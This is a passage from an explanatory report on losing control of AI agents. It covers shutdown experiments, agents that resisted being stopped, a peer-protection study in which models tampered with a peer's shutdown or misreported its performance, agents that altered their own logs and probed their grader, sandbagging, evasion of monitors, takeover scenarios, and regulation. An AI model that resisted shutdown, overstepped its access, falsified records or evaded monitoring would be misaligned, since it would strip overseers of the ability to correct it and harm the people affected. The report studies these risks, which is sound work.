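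| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

The 13 aspects in the table take 29 tests to measure. The researchers then multiply the three factor scores, because they consider a model dangerous only if it has all three factors. For example, a model that scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.20 overall. If better monitoring lowers the last score to 0.1, the product drops to 0.04, whereas an average would only drop from 0.6 to about 0.47.

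Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failure by putting 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A model failed if it both reached a harmful objective and got past an AI monitor. The correlation between a model's score and its failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Across individual models and scenarios it was 0.57. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion.

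A correlation from 13 models is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. Some correlation was also to be expected, because the researchers built each scenario from the same aspects that the score measures. Multiplying the factors is risky too, because a model that recognises the tests and hides its motives would score close to zero on that factor, and therefore overall, however capable it was. The score looks more useful for deciding which weakness to fix than for declaring a model safe.

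### Telling an agent to stop

When Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails, she told it to stop, but it kept going. SmarterArticles reports that she later asked the agent whether it remembered that it needed her approval, and it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. That reply is poor evidence of what happened, because a language model can produce a plausible confession without access to the cause of its earlier behaviour.

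Yue's message could stop the agent only if the agent read and followed it. A real off switch would end the program or cut its access to the mailbox, however the agent interpreted the message. Yue had such a switch, but it was on a different machine from the one she was holding.

### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether AI models would let themselves be shut down. It gave each model a series of simple maths problems on a computer and warned it partway through that the computer would shut the model down before it finished. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Without that instruction, models from Anthropic and Google sometimes interfered too.

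Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the two researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting.

Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish describe in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Clearer and stronger instructions made a large difference, but some models still interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, in one case 97% of the time. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their standing rules there.

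The models interfered with shutdown to finish an assigned task, so avoiding shutdown looks more like a subgoal they chose than a wish to survive. The reply therefore weakens the more dramatic interpretation of the experiments. It is less reassuring about safety, because a person shutting down an agent in an emergency may not have worded its instructions perfectly.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues tested whether models would also protect other models. They told each of seven models about its past dealings with another AI agent, then gave it a job that would lead to that agent's shutdown. The researchers never told the models to protect the agent, but some misreported its performance or tampered with the shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown 15% of the time when the agent had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative.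 Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes objected openly and tried to change the user's mind, which left the decision with the user.

The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have been acting out a role implied by the story. The finding matters most for companies that let AI agents supervise other agents, because the system told to stop an agent may have worked with that agent before.

Rudaw reports that the UN panel also found, in its first assessment in July 2026, that some AI systems had resisted shutdown. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

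### Why one off switch may not be enough

Even a fully obedient agent can be hard to stop if there are many copies of it. A model is a set of files that a company can run thousands of times at once and save in several versions. When OpenAI shut down its research models in July, it missed one version and took six more days to find it, even though every copy was on OpenAI's own computers.

Agents also hand work to other agents. Stopping the agent at the top does not stop the rest unless somebody has built the system to do that. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, continued for another day after its leading coordinators had stopped.

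If a stop command has a 99.9% chance of working on each of 1,200 agents, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all of them is only about 30%. It is usually better to take away something they all need, such as their computing power or their passwords, but harmless agents may need the same thing.

The users of an agent may need it too. If the bakery suspends its purchasing agent on a Thursday night, the shops may have no flour on Saturday, and the staff who once ordered it by hand may have left. So even after noticing a problem, the manager has a reason to wait for more certainty before stopping the agent. Acting early would be easier if the bakery had practised ordering by hand, or could suspend payments while leaving the stock reports running. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes a bill, the AI Kill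 Switch Act, that would require developers to be able to slow or suspend a system as well as shut it down.

People could probably still stop the agents of early 2026 once they found them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. Agents have become much more capable since then. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, but noted that agents had already broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. A developer's off switch would no longer be enough if a model could keep running on computers the developer did not control.

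### Which actions people can reverse

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The bakery's manager could reverse some of the agent's actions fully, some partly and others not at all.

| The agent's action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a price list | Restore the earlier version | Sales at the wrong price |
| Deletes a file | Recover it from a backup | Work since the last backup |
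| Orders flour | Cancel before delivery | Cancellation fees |
| Pays a false invoice | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Reveals a password | Replace it | Anything an intruder did first |
| Publishes staff records | Take the page down | Copies that other people made |

Whether an action can be undone often depends on what people did to prepare. SmarterArticles describes an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* in which Claude Code, asked to do a cleanup job, deleted the only copy of a file of passwords for a live system. If someone had kept a second copy, the file could have been restored with little trouble.

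A delay in noticing and stopping an agent can also make reversible actions irreversible. Suppose the mill lets the bakery cancel an order within two hours, and the bakery's agent places one order a minute for 168 minutes, the time it took to notice and stop OpenAI's agent. If the manager starts cancelling only when the agent has stopped, it is too late to cancel the first 48 orders.

Harm also becomes harder to undo once it spreads to other people's systems. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, taking it down from the public repository did not remove it from the 15 systems that had already installed it.

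Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also distinguishes monitoring after an action from measures that block it, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Checking afterwards can be enough for a changed price list, but an unrecoverable payment needs a check beforehand. The report treats "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, as a special case. There would be no single action to block or reverse.

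### Agent identifiers and activity logs

People have to identify the responsible agent before they can stop it or repair the damage. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed three aids. An *agent identifier* shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, specifies which one, and can include details such as who runs it. Real-time monitoring flags problems as they occur, and an *activity log* records what the agent did. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues added ways to tie an agent's actions to a responsible person or company and to undo those actions.

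If the bakery's agent identified itself to the mill, a mill worker who noticed 150 strange orders would know who to call. The manager could check a log to see which orders to cancel. Hugging Face might have traced its attackers in hours if they had carried identifiers.

But an agent that breaks in with stolen passwords has no reason to carry its own identifier. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would have to tell agents from people, and agents could still pass through sites that did not check. Identifiers can also be wrong, as when one of OpenAI's agents posted under another's name. Identifiers are therefore most useful for tracing accidents by agents that are not hiding.

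Logs can be unreliable too. Some of OpenAI's agents made small changes to the records of their own actions. Rein argues that when an AI system might act as an adversary, people should treat everything it writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display its work as carefully as any other critical security system. Rein thinks today's models are still fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour, and the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. Blocking an agent from writing to its own log stops it from editing the record, but it can still leave a misleading account of its reasons.

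A complete log is also of little use if nobody can read it. Axios reports that the outside investigators at OpenAI relied so heavily on AI to analyse the agents' records that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation". Detailed logs also reduce users' privacy, since a record of everything an agent does for someone reveals much of that person's life.

### Incident reporting and other borrowed methods

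The UN panel's brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but makes no recommendations. These industries share incident reports, let outsiders examine their systems, and use several layers of safeguards so that one failure does not cause a disaster.

Layers of checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss one harmful action in ten, independently, only one in 1,000 will get past all three. But they may all fail together if they rely on the same log and an agent has altered it. After its own incident, OpenAI concluded that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another.

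If companies report incidents, the combined reports can reveal patterns that no single company would see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices for designers: the system's goal, who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

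When OpenAI staff first saw agents using a message board in May, nobody outside the company had been hurt, so a rule that covered only actual harm would not have required a report. A rule that also covered near misses would have required one, but it would also bring in many trivial reports.

A reporting system can also miss incidents that involve undeployed models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for compulsory reporting of security threats from AI systems after deployment. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never released, so such a rule might not have applied to them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

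In UVA Darden's article, the researcher Laseter warns that badly designed mandates could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily, leaving both government and industry less well informed. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, written by a pilot, suggests a compromise for SAFE, a system for reporting AI incidents. Reports would stay confidential but the lessons would be public, and the company involved could correct errors but would not be the sole judge of whether publication was safe.

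Even a good reporting system covers only the incidents people notice. In the press release for the UN panel's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, panel member Qinghua Lu warns that the practices of other industries may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor. Unlike aircraft, agents can try to learn how they will be checked. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to work out what their grader would look for.

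Reports also have to reach people who are willing to act on them. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quoted a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives with concerns about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A better reporting channel would have changed little in that case, because the warning had already reached the people who could have acted on it.

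## How lost supervision could become a catastrophe, and who doubts it

People regained control after the failures of 2026. Some researchers worry most about an outcome from which people could not recover. They call human extinction, or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, an *existential catastrophe*.

Researchers have described three main ways lost supervision could become a catastrophe. One very capable system could take over, many agents could act or fail together, or people could gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back.

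### Takeover by a single system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). A developer builds an AI system whose final goal differs from what people want. The system realises that people would correct it if they knew, so it behaves well while it is weak. It becomes more capable, perhaps by doing AI research itself, and quietly gathers money, computing power and control of other machines. Once it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world, it stops pretending. It might then use up the land and energy people need, even if it has nothing against them.

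Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly have the wrong goals. AI companies adjust billions of numbers in a model until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and the goals it learns may match the intended ones only in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, though people later invented sweeteners that provide almost none.

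The investigations of 2026 found no independent final goal in any model, but a subgoal that a model chooses, such as seizing computing power, could also set off the rest of the chain.

The chain depends most on the decisive advantage. Without it, people can still fight back, as OpenAI did after its agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. A system might gain that advantage if AI research sped up sharply once AI did most of it. OpenAI's agents have made progress towards such a speed-up, and already complete many short research tasks unaided. But experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is.

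### Many agents acting or failing together

A group of agents could do what none of them could do alone. Agents at different organisations could find a way to communicate, adopt a common aim and divide up the work. They could gain access to systems in many places, so that if people stopped some of them, the others would continue.

OpenAI's agents went through much of this chain in July 2026, but nearly all of them ran on the same model, and their aims came from a test they were trying to pass. A catastrophe of this kind would probably require an aim that spread among agents with different developers and tasks, and outlasted the situation in which it arose. There is no good evidence yet that any aim has done this.

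Agents can also fail together without sharing any aim. Suppose 200 hospitals each use an AI agent to manage their beds and staff, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, about two hospitals a year have a crisis, and their neighbours can take in the patients. If all 200 agents run on the same model and share the same flaw, there may be a 1% chance each year that every hospital fails at once. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case none of the hospitals can take in another's patients.

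Shared flaws are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that when similar agents check one another's work and make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. If a flaw makes every copy of a model miss the same 2% of harmful actions, at least 2% will get through however many copies a company uses as reviewers.

The most important premise is that the backups share the weakness of the systems they are meant to replace. Companies can test this premise by running different models on the same cases, and they can keep some checks that do not depend on AI.

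### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any system trying to take it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or system is the cause. "Multipolar" means that many people, companies or AI systems hold power.

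In one scenario, companies automate their management and trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Critch blames the competitive pressure to produce, under which a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to another. He calls this pressure a *robust agent-agnostic process* because it leads to much the same result whichever companies take part.

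One reader asked what would go wrong at a firm whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders. Such a firm could automate fully, join the same network and produce about as efficiently as the others, so it is unclear why it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) answer by looking beyond the single firm to economies, states and cultures. These serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

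The chain of events begins when AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Employers can copy an AI system using only computing power instead of spending years training a human expert, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or pay payroll taxes on it. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind, so even reluctant ones hand over decisions to AI. People stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which makes AI more necessary.

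The loss then spreads from the economy to politics. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers. Suppose that is 60 out of a total of 100, and AI then raises the total to 1,000. If the workers' share falls to 12%, they earn 120. They are twice as rich, but their spending has much less influence on what the economy produces. This is *relative disempowerment*, and it could look like a boom. If their share falls to 3%, they earn only 30, while automated companies compete with them for land and energy. This is *absolute disempowerment*, in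 which people may struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which capable AI leads to lost jobs and people then cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come late in that path, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

All this depends heavily on the premise that if institutions no longer needed human work, they would stop serving people. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Retired people receive pensions without working, partly because they vote, and Norway remained a democracy after it grew rich on oil. But people still staff the courts, police forces and armies that enforce election results and property rights, and nobody has seen what would happen if machines did those jobs too.

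*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by depriving AI companies of customers or provoking governments to intervene.

### What superintelligence adds

Any of these paths could in principle lead to catastrophe without superintelligence, but an AI system far more capable than people would make each of them easier.

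| Ability | Takeover by one system | Many agents together | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | It acts before people can respond | A plan or fault spreads before anyone can isolate it | Companies that wait for human decisions fall further behind |
| Persuasion | It recruits helpers and talks people out of stopping it | Agents win over people who might have objected | People come to prefer that AI decides |
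| Planning | It builds up resources for years without revealing its aim | Agents coordinate long projects in many places | AI advice is right so often that ignoring it seems reckless |
| Anticipating correction | It behaves well until correction can no longer work | Agents make copies and backups before a shutdown | AI systems find ways around new limits as soon as people set them |

The ability to anticipate correction may be the most dangerous of these. People usually make technology safe by letting it fail on a small scale and fixing what went wrong. That works badly if a system can tell when people are testing it, as recent models often can, and behaves badly only afterwards. Gradual disempowerment depends least on superintelligence, because companies will hand over work to any system that does it well enough for less money.

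### What would make the loss permanent

Oppressive governments have often fallen because they depended on soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and on workers, who produce little when they are starving. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence, since an economy and a state run by machines could keep working while failing to meet basic human needs. People might also forget how to do the work themselves, which Bainbridge feared would happen to later generations of plant operators. A misaligned system with a decisive advantage would have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals or building a rival.

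If people had a steady 5% chance each year of regaining control, the chance that they would still lack it after 50 years would be about 8%. If the yearly chance instead started at 5% and shrank by a tenth each year as skills faded and dependence grew, there would be about a 60% chance that people never regained control. Recovery therefore depends heavily on acting early and on staying able to run services such as hospitals and power grids without AI.

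### Whether AI systems would want power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power because they evolved as social animals that compete for status. They argued that AI systems, which lack this history, would not have the same drive unless someone built it in.

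The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in an online debate that even a robot told only to fetch coffee, with no wish to dominate, has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is the argument from instrumental convergence. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine open-ended objectives without building in safeguards.

The incidents of 2026 support part of each argument. The agents broke into outside systems without any sign of wanting power for its own sake. OpenAI and AISI had also switched off safeguards on purpose, so even sensible designers may leave them out. LeCun's answer works better for machines whose designers write down the objective than for language models, which learn their aims in training. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people seeking power.

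### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the slow adoption of those products. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to notice failures and respond.

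Narayanan and Kapoor also think an AI system would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones, so a badly flawed system would fail before it could do much harm. They doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, one of the advantages in the table would be weaker.

Some later evidence fits their view. The Decoder reported that AI agents were thriving in software development but barely existed elsewhere. OpenAI also found in tests that the set-up of its public product made attacks on outside systems far rarer.

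Slow adoption offers less protection against models that AI companies have not released, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Trying a system in minor jobs first would not expose one that behaved well in order to gain trust. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the claim that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", although it accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

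Slow adoption would not prevent gradual disempowerment either, since that could take decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee company bosses deferring to AI on most or all big decisions. If they do, they will remain in control only if they can still judge the advice and reject it without ruining the company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to preserve that ability, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode it.

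Much of the disagreement is about which mistake would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose likely harms include inequality. They prefer to make society more resilient. That would help whether or not AI is a normal technology, since a resilient society is more likely to recover from a loss of control, but it might not be enough against a system with a decisive advantage.

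LeCun and Zador's article and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay predate the incidents of 2026. Those incidents weaken the claim that ordinary care will keep agents within bounds, but they do not settle whether a takeover is possible.

### Rival systems as a check

Another objection is that other AI systems would stop any one system from taking over. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in 2023 that people should make AI systems compete and expose one another's misdeeds, much as rival lawyers and companies do.

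This could work if the systems were about equally capable, did not share flaws, and benefited from protecting people. So far, agents have been unreliable guards. The investigators found no OpenAI agent that told a human about the attack on Hugging Face. In experiments by Potter and colleagues, some models tampered with another agent's shutdown.

Even well-matched rival AI systems might restrain one another without protecting people, just as two empires can keep the peace by dividing up a third country. Rivalry makes it harder for one system to gain a decisive advantage, but it also adds to the competitive pressure that drives gradual disempowerment. A company that fears its competitors' AI has less reason to slow down its own for human review.

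### Multiplying uncertain steps

A story with many steps can feel convincing because each step seems plausible, even when the whole story is unlikely. To estimate the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and gave each one a probability, assuming the previous ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
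|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that are highly capable and can plan strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
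| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying probabilities can also produce an estimate that is too low. Splitting a story into more steps lowers the product unless the estimates for the individual steps rise. Ten steps at 80% each come to about 11%, though someone who considered the same story as a whole might give it a much higher probability. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and says that people often fail to consider how much likelier the later steps become once the earlier ones have happened.

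New evidence can also change the probabilities of several steps at once. If Carlsmith's first two steps were certain, the product of his probabilities would rise to about 10%. Any one path is also enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each of the three paths described above had a 5% chance. The chance of at least one would be about 14% if they were independent, and 5% if they always happened together.

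The sceptics are therefore right that no detailed story deserves much confidence, but this does not make the total risk negligible. Carlsmith's table is most useful for showing where people disagree. For example, LeCun would give a low probability to misaligned systems seeking power, while Narayanan and Kapoor would give a low probability to such systems gaining enough power that people lose control.

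### What experts estimate

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

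For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming "business as usual" and then assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

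| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure among developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The closest category to loss of control was AI pursuing its own goals, which included seeking power and deceiving people. The experts also rated multi-agent risks and the loss of human agency. They gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with pragmatic efforts to reduce them.

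In their comments, they described these risks differently. One worried less about a sudden leap by a single system than about many agents that coordinate faster than people can intervene. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off. A third thought that multi-agent systems mostly make other risks worse and that proper controls could limit the danger. Some doubted that AI systems have goals.

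These figures include catastrophes that people could recover from, such as a financial crash that cost $100 billion, so they are not estimates of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the figures also can't be added up. The risks overlap heavily, because a single cyberattack by a misaligned agent could belong to several categories. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more if those 18 risks were independent.

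The way the researchers recruited experts may have raised the estimates. People who agree to join a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and some of the experts had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people invited directly or through other participants, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, which they may take especially seriously. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

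In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a broader survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more likely, which suggests that the wording alone may have shifted the median by as much as 5 percentage points.

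## Who must supervise, and who answers for the harm

People disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, but AI agents already cause ordinary damage, and regulators and courts have to decide who should have supervised the agents and who pays. Few laws mention AI agents explicitly. The EU has no dedicated law for them, only several overlapping ones, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*. Among these, Article 14 of the AI Act contains the most explicit duty to supervise.

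### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. The rest are systems intended for use in any of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and law enforcement. The bakery's purchasing agent belongs to neither group, so Article 14 would not require anyone to supervise it. An agent that sorted the bakery's job applications would be high-risk.

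The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category, but that its definitions are broad enough to include them. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

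Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable a human overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | Why it may be hard with a hiring agent |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies | It may assess applicants faster than anyone can follow |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness may not keep a tired person alert |
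| (c) Interpret its output correctly | A rejection may depend on many earlier steps, some by other agents |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The agent may have already sent the rejection |
| (e) Intervene, or press a stop button that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Half the applicants may have interview invitations and the rest no answer |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

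### When the duty begins

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to systems in the eight areas from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, the National Law Review reports. Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, it will apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

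The duty may never apply to some older systems. If a vendor releases a hiring agent in November 2027, the rules will cover it only if the vendor later makes significant changes to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, so how many agents the rules cover will depend heavily on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

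### Why the rule fits agents poorly

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve over agents, partly because agents often act too fast for an overseer to follow.

An agent may also start sub-agents, which can keep working after someone stops the original agent. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents. That could work well within one company, but agents from different companies may have no common layer to oversee.

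Irreversible acts are another problem. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that people can roll a system back only if it has a safe state to return to. The bakery can apologise to an applicant it wrongly rejected, but the applicant may have taken another job. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that a kill switch works only if its designers can specify in advance what should trigger it. This is a stronger objection to automatic switches than to Article 14's stop button, because a person can respond to trouble nobody foresaw, if they notice it.

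Supervision can also use up most of the time that an agent saves. Suppose a recruiter needs six minutes to judge an application without an agent and five minutes to check an agent's verdict properly. Checking every verdict saves only one minute per application. Checking one in ten saves an average of 5.5 minutes but leaves 90% of the verdicts unreviewed.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and its wording about proportionate measures allows sampling or checks at important steps. The larger weakness may be that the Act requires less of deployers than of providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

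The EU AI Act does not make clear whether deployers must put into practice the oversight measures that providers design. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that they do not have to. But deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 mentions their freedom to organise their own resources when "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that lawmakers expected deployers to implement them. A deployer that wanted to do very little could still exploit the vagueness.

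The Act has separate rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice requires its signatories to assess the risk of loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not. Gardhouse and colleagues find little in the code about how to reduce that risk, and nothing specific about emergency stops.

### Singapore's framework for agents

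Singapore has official guidance specifically on AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a January press release from the country's digital ministry, describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses on deploying agents responsibly. The current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's media and technology regulator published in May and updated in June.

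The framework distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do. It describes four levels of human involvement. In the bakery, the manager could approve every action, approve significant steps such as any payment, approve only critical steps such as payments above €5,000, or observe and audit the results later.

IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly auditing the oversight. Companies can, for instance, track how often supervisors override the agent and how quickly they respond, because a manager who approves 500 orders in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not reading them.

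This advice addresses speed and irreversibility more directly than Article 14 does, and it applies to the purchasing agent as well as the hiring agent. Its weakness is that it is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, so in Singapore, as elsewhere, much depends on the ordinary law of liability.

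### A worked case: one agent hires another

Suppose the bakery's purchasing manager tells the agent to find cold storage for a large order of butter by Friday. The agent hires a storage broker's agent without asking anyone. The broker's agent finds that every cold room is full, so it uses a login it was never meant to have and cancels a cheesemaker's booking. Warehouse staff move the cheese out, and €30,000 worth of it spoils.

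The cheesemaker could use three bodies of law. The details vary between countries, but the general principles are similar.

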